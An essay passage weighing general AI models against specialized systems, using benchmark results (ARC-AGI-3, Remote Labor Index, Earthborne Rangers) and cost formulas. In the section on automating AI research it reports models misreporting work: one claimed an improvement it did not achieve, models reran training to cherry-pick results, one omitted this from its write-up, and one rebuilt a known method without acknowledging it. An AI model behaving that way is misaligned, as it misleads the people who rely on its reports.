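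A stronger reason for caution is that chess engines and factoring programs are unusually easy to test. An engine can play a thousand games overnight against opponents of known strength, and anyone can check a factorization with one multiplication. An agent can therefore find its own mistakes and try again without human help. It could write a program for medical diagnosis just as quickly, but it would need patients, and often months, to find out whether the diagnoses were right.

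## How much preparation does a general model still need for a new task?

Claude's chess engine and factoring program came from fields where people had already published many working designs. A task that nobody has described or practiced is a harder test of generality. If a model does well only at tasks its developers have prepared it for, developers are still doing the engineering that Hayes-Roth complained about, but earlier, when they choose training data, build practice problems and write the harness.

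### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games that come without instructions on the controls or how to win. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and has a few keys to press, and in some games can also click on a cell. In the game ls20, the player has to discover that the keys move a small block through a maze, that the exit opens only if the player's symbol matches the one shown there, and that crossing certain squares changes the player's symbol. Someone pressing keys at random would win the first level about once in 355 attempts.

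According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, the designers tried to make each game new by avoiding letters, numbers and familiar pictures. They also checked whether one program could solve two games while being less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, which would mean the games were probably too similar. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two finished it.

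The score for each level depends on how many actions the player needs. If a typical successful person needs 10 actions and a model needs 20, the model gets (10/20)² = 25% for that level. The testers stop a model at five times the human number, so a level solved at that limit earns 4%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total, so a model that solved only the first level of every such game, as efficiently as a person, would score 6.7%.

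In March, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%. It must have failed most of the first levels or wasted many actions on them. Scores then rose quickly. The November figures below come from ARC Prize and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes ARC Prize's results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

| Model | Standard harness | Harness adapted to OpenAI's models |
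|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 79% | |

The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next, and shortens the conversation when it grows too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for several levels of reasoning effort. At the "low" setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% with the standard harness and 98.0% with the adapted one.

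The gap therefore mostly measures how well a model can resume work after losing its earlier reasoning. It has little to do with preparation for these particular games, because neither harness contains hints about them and OpenAI's memory features are useful for any long task. Developers had to build those features once, but don't have to rebuild them for each task.

A harness can also contain a lot of help with one kind of task. Before the release, a team at Duke University built a harness around three of the games. On a variant of a fourth game, which the team had not seen, it raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1%. On a fifth, also new to the team, the score was 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize took this as evidence that specially engineered harnesses don't carry over to new games, but it is better evidence that such transfer is unpredictable, since the harness did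 help on one of the two.

GPT-6 Astra could do some of this engineering itself. In another test, it could write and run programs. One game was a maze with guards and moving patrols, and Astra wrote its own programs for it, each as narrow as a chess engine. The first found routes, the second handled combat, the third predicted the patrols, and the last compared those predictions with what Astra saw.

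### Practice or adaptation?

The rise from 0.5% to 79% took eight months, and it isn't clear how much of it came from practice on similar games. ARC Prize published 25 games as examples. A developer could build thousands more of the same kind, let a model practice on them, and keep the reasoning that led to wins.

ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, whose puzzles represent colored grids as arrays of digits. While solving one, a version of Google's Gemini 3 wrote that 3 meant green and 6 meant magenta. This was correct, but the prompt had not mentioned colors or the name of the benchmark, so the model had evidently seen such puzzles in training.

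The private games used for the official scores are deliberately unlike the public ones, which makes this kind of preparation less useful. A model that has practiced on other games still has to work out the rules of each private game. GPT-6 Astra did this efficiently, using fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. If practice taught it to explore, guess a rule and test the guess, that skill has uses beyond the benchmark. But ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most real work.

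The efficiency was also only in the number of actions, not in money. Testing GPT-6 Astra on 55 games with the adapted harness cost $18,817, or about $342 per game. Human participants received about $12.78 for each game they attempted and another $5 if they finished it. Even if only two people in ten could finish a game, ten attempts would cost $137.80, or about $69 per success. The model needed no engineer to prepare it for a new game, but each game cost about five times as much as one human success at that rate.

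### Freelance projects and research

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures something closer to what Hayes-Roth's customers wanted. It uses 240 freelance projects that clients had paid for, such as animations, architectural drawings and small games. The AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and people judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's.

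The best agent succeeded at 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page from November 2026, reports a score of 41.3% for that model. The previous version, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%.

The projects cost about $630 on average. A client could let the model try each one first and hire a professional only when it fails. If the projects it completes are typical in price, a success rate of 41.3% saves the client an average of about $260 per project (0.413 × $630), minus the cost of running the model and checking its work. At a success rate of 2.5%, the saving would have been about $16, which would hardly have paid for the checking.

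The clients wrote their briefs for people, so the user did almost no work to adapt the model to a new project. But the score alone doesn't show whether a rise of more than 20 percentage points between two versions came from better general abilities, practice on similar projects, or both.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on work done by Epoch AI's own staff, such as graphic design and planning a research project. These tasks require a model to gather context and use several tools. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the marks on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that six models, including the two in the title, still fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A mark of 65% may be worth much less than 65% of a finished job, since someone has to find and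 correct the faults.

Models have more trouble discovering something new. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a way to improve an already trained language model. They compared the results with SDPO, a recent human-designed method in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. The two models had not seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips and no internet access.

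GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but it also slowed training. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15%. Claude Fable 5's method brought no real improvement, although the model claimed it had.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results, which makes a useless method look better than it is. If random variation moves each score by about one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average even if nothing has improved. Fable 5 wrote in its own notes that the repeated runs were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol did not mention them in its write-up. Anyone who wants to use such research must therefore check it carefully, which adds work to the next project.

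Newer models came out while Owen and Bye were working, and their training data probably included material about SDPO. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 could not match the original paper's score even when the testers gave it the paper's text. The models therefore had trouble making a known idea work as well as coming up with new ones.

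This is only one method, and Owen and Bye chose it because it had succeeded, so the test compares models with a successful piece of research rather than with an average researcher. Most human researchers given the same assignment would probably not have found anything as good in the equivalent of 3,000 GPU-hours either.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test that avoids part of this problem. Agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They completed the engineering without human help, but the papers' own authors graded the results and rejected both. This fits the rest of the evidence, which shows that models can often carry out an unfamiliar project from a short description but do much worse when nobody can tell them exactly what would count as success.

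### The complaint in its modern form

In late 2025, Ilya Sutskever and Dwarkesh Patel made arguments very similar to Hayes-Roth's, but about language models. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence. Patel, a podcaster, interviewed him for his show that November.

Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He found it hard to reconcile their excellent test scores with the mistakes they made in ordinary use. A model might fix one bug in a program and introduce another, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. He suspected that this gap arose partly because researchers choose practice problems that resemble the tests they want to do well on.

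Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practices for 10,000 hours, learns every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practices for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. He thinks models are like the first student, but with even more practice.

Sutskever accepted that evolution gives people a head start in sight and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and evolution can hardly have prepared them for those. He concluded that people probably have a better way of learning, and that machines could have one too.

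Patel set out the economic side of the argument in *Thoughts on AI progress* (December 2025). AI companies pay for training that teaches models to use a web browser or build a financial model in a spreadsheet. Patel thought this was strange if the models would soon be able to learn on the job, as a new employee does. If they can't, he argued, very capable general AI is not close.

Patel's example was a biologist who examines microscope slides to decide whether a dot is a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or something that resembles one. An AI researcher replied that this is a standard image recognition problem. Patel agreed but said this missed the point, because the next laboratory prepares its slides differently and the same biologist does hundreds of other small tasks that depend on the workplace. He argued that building a training procedure for each task would not be worthwhile, and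 that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build one for them.

Developers call the practice settings they build "environments". To teach a model to clean up sales records, for example, someone has to make a copy of a spreadsheet program, fill a file with realistic mistakes, write a request, and write a program that checks the result. This resembles a knowledge engineer's work in the 1980s, except that the engineer now specifies how to recognize a good answer and the model learns how to produce one.

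Building environments to train AI agents is expensive. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents* (2025) cites a report that leaders at Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. The startup Mechanize was offering software engineers $500,000 salaries to build them.

The ARC-AGI-3 paper makes the strongest form of the complaint, arguing that a reasoning model can automate a field only if its pretraining covered the field well and a program can check the answers exactly. Human reasoning, by contrast, "is *not* bound by domain knowledge". The paper describes a real pattern in models, but its claim about humans is exaggerated. The Indian children who could calculate change in a market but not on a worksheet were using reasoning that depended on the setting.

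### More variety, or more customers

One reply to the complaint is that practice on enough different tasks may produce general ability, just as training on enough different text did. Mechanize's *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025) makes this argument. It notes that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, practiced on about 600,000 mathematics problems. If each took a person five minutes, all of them would take 50,000 hours, or less than six years of continuous work. The essay proposes the equivalent of about 10,000 years of practice, spread over thousands of environments.

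Mechanize sells environments, so it had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but experiments also support the idea. An agent that had practiced on 16,000 levels of CoinRun did nearly as well on new levels as on old ones, and language models improved at other reasoning problems after practicing on 100 games. But those experiments tested fairly similar tasks or small models. The leading models' progress in 2026 is consistent with Mechanize's prediction but doesn't prove it, because their developers changed many other things at the same time.

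The other reply does not require any generalization. A company has to train each human accountant separately, but a laboratory can train a model once and run as many copies as it likes. Spending $200,000 to teach a model to use one popular accounting program may make sense if 100,000 businesses use that program.

The cost formula needs another term to show this. Let e be the cost of building practice for one task, and M the number of customers who need that task. Each customer's share is e/M, on top of the adaptation cost a that the customer pays directly.

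| Customers who need the task (M) | Share of a $200,000 environment (e/M) |
|---|---|
| 1 | $200,000 |
| 100 | $2,000 |
| 10,000 | $20 |
| 100,000 | $2 |

Patel's biologist is in the top row. Many laboratories need to recognize macrophages, but perhaps only one prepares slides exactly that way. The reply about copies is therefore convincing for common software and standard professional work, but much weaker for the details of a particular workplace. Hayes-Roth had the same difficulty with schedules, which were agreed plans in one company and contracts in another.

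General models reduce some of this fitting. Hayes-Roth had seen projects delayed by years because they had to be connected to other computers. A model that can read a screen and use a mouse and keyboard can often work with existing software without a special connection. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 72.6% on a test of using ordinary computer programs, at about 40 minutes per task. OpenAI also updated the harness of its coding tool Codex to make computer use faster, and Cognition added Astra to the harness of its agent Devin on the day of the release. Developers still have to work on harnesses, but one harness serves many tasks, so each improvement applies to all of them.

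### Learning on the job

Patel's objection would not apply to a model that could learn the details of a workplace by itself. Developers usually stop changing a model's weights before they release it, so the model has to keep anything it learns after that in its prompt or in written notes. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench*, a set of tasks on which agents can work for more than 12 hours, is based on a similar argument, that no fixed training set can cover everything because new tools and problems keep appearing.

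In 2026, Epoch AI used the board game Earthborne Rangers to test how well a model learns from practice. The player explores a wilderness and tries to complete up to 21 objectives. Few people have written about the game. An experienced player takes two to four hours to play the tested part once. The model receives the rules, plays repeatedly and takes notes.

The first results supported Sutskever and Patel. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) found no improvement over 30 rounds of play. An expert completed 20 objectives, and the models completed far fewer. The models hardly tried different decks, though the strongest deck might be worth twice as much as the weakest. They also played carelessly. The player loses cards through "fatigue", and the day ends when the deck is empty. Random play lost 3.5 cards per turn, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1,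 and the expert lost about 0.6.

Even a written guide with an experienced player's advice added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, although a more detailed guide later helped more. Epoch AI concluded that models were still fairly limited by what their training had covered. It also said that AI companies could probably improve the scores with focused training but hadn't made this a priority.

Within a few months, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card, according to Epoch AI's October update. The best human player had found the same trick. Epoch AI then banned the card because it wanted to measure skill at the whole game.

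To separate learning from existing skill, Epoch AI compares a model's results in two games played after eight practice games with its results in two games played without practice. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a page it updates as it tests new models, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one setting, while other leading models gained two or three. Earlier models had gained nothing or had done worse after practice.

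More recent models learn better still. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou identifies Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first to improve substantially over ten rounds of play. The comparison with people may be slightly unfair to the models. Epoch AI measured human learning as the improvement from a person's first two games to their last two, and people knew that the first games would not count. If they experimented in those games instead of trying to win, their improvement looks larger than it was.

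These results weaken the claim that models cannot learn on the job, but what the models learn is stored only in their notes. If a company deletes the notes, the model loses what it learned. The model must also reread the notes each time, which costs money and leaves less room for the task. But a thousand copies of the model can use the same notes immediately, whereas a thousand new employees would each have to learn from experience or from one another.

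The notes also have to be good. An independent reviewer of Epoch AI's benchmark found that agents often filled their notes with anecdotes instead of strategies and left contradictions in them. Dedicated memory software doesn't easily solve this. *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement* summarizes CL-BENCH, a benchmark in which models learned over a series of tasks, from software engineering to forecasting disease outbreaks. Keeping the earlier material in the prompt worked better than using dedicated memory products, though the test used models from earlier in the year.

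A board game also gives much clearer feedback than most jobs. The result of each game shows which objectives the model has completed, but the biologist might not find out for months, if ever, that some dots were not macrophages.

### What the next task costs

Actual prices give a rough idea of when a general model is worth building. SACON's builders needed about four person-months to write the knowledge for one expert system. At an assumed $15,000 per month, F would be $60,000 today. Suppose that adapting a general model to the same job costs $10,000, mostly for testing, and take the reported $1 billion for environments as the cost of the base, B. The break-even point is

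1,000,000,000 / (60,000 − 10,000) = 20,000 systems

For comparison, the US government's database of occupations lists about 19,000 tasks, but the model doesn't need to do all of them. If 100 companies would each have built their own system for every task, 200 tasks are enough.

The true cost of the base is higher, since it includes pretraining, salaries and failed experiments. At $20 billion, the break-even point would be 400,000 systems, or 4,000 tasks at 100 companies each. That is a lot for one supplier of expert systems in 1984, but not for a company that sells the same model worldwide. The result still depends mainly on *a*, as it did for Hayes-Roth. If testing and fitting the model to each workplace cost $59,000 instead of $10,000, even the $1 billion base would need a million systems to pay for itself.

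The formula also needs a cost for each use. A large general model can be cheap to adapt and expensive to run, while a specialized one may be the opposite. Say that the specialized system costs F to build and s for each use, and that the general model costs a to adapt and g for each use. The specialized system is cheaper after

(F − a) / (g − s) uses

as long as g is greater than s. For example, a bank might want to sort incoming letters by subject. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output. With 2,000 tokens in and 100 out, each letter costs 1.6 + 0.4 = 2 cents. If adapting the model costs $1,000, and a small specialized classifier costs $50,000 to build and almost nothing to run, the classifier becomes cheaper after 2.45 million letters. A bank that receives 10,000 letters a day would reach that point in eight months, while a small firm might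 never reach it.

The bank could also use a general model at a tenth of the price, in which case the classifier would take almost seven years to pay for itself. Many customers evidently make this calculation. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that the price of Fable 5.2 is already too high to justify for many tasks.

### Where specialized systems are still better

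A specialized system is usually the better choice when a task comes up very often, high accuracy matters, and the builders have plenty of data or a good simulator. Chess meets all these conditions, and Stockfish is stronger and cheaper to run than the general models.

Other games show the same difference. In *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (2026), Chen reports that leading general models won more than 90% of games at the easiest setting of Slay the Spire, a card game, but at most 20% at the hardest. A few months earlier, they could barely win at all. By contrast, a specialized program called Ataraxos plays Stratego, a board game in which players cannot see the identity of the opponent's pieces, well enough to beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer by 15 games to one, with four draws, according to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026).

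Ataraxos learned from 163 million games against itself and has a second neural network that estimates what the hidden pieces are. That network would be useless in a game without hidden pieces. The builders of Ataraxos could add it because they knew exactly what the program would have to do, which is an advantage of specialization.

Weather forecasting shows why the form of the data matters. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind described in Science in 2023, learned from 39 years of weather records. It produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip, and it was more accurate than the leading conventional forecast on about 90% of the measures its developers tested. It covers the Earth with about a million points and uses 227 numbers for each, such as temperature and wind at different heights, so describing the weather at a single moment takes about 236 million numbers.

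A language model would have to write each of these numbers as text. At three tokens per number and Fable 5.2's price, writing out the weather at one moment would cost about $28,000. GraphCast predicts the weather in six-hour steps, so writing a ten-day forecast, which takes 40 steps, would cost more than $1.1 million, even if the language model could calculate the answers. It makes much more sense for the general model to run GraphCast and explain the forecast.

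Predicting protein structure is similar. AlphaFold 2, another Google DeepMind system, takes the sequence of a protein's building blocks and predicts the positions of its atoms in space. It learned from roughly 170,000 structures that scientists had determined by experiment, and its network handles distances between parts of the protein in a way that suits geometry. A description in words would be a poor substitute for the coordinates. Goldfeder and colleagues' prediction that specialized systems will keep outperforming general ones is therefore quite plausible for tasks like these, at least when the cost of computing is included.

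General models may also make specialized systems more common by making them cheaper to build. Suppose the bank uses a coding agent, itself a general model, to build its mail classifier, and this reduces the cost from $50,000 to $5,000. If sorting the mail with a general model costs two cents per letter, the classifier would pay for itself after 250,000 letters, or 25 days.
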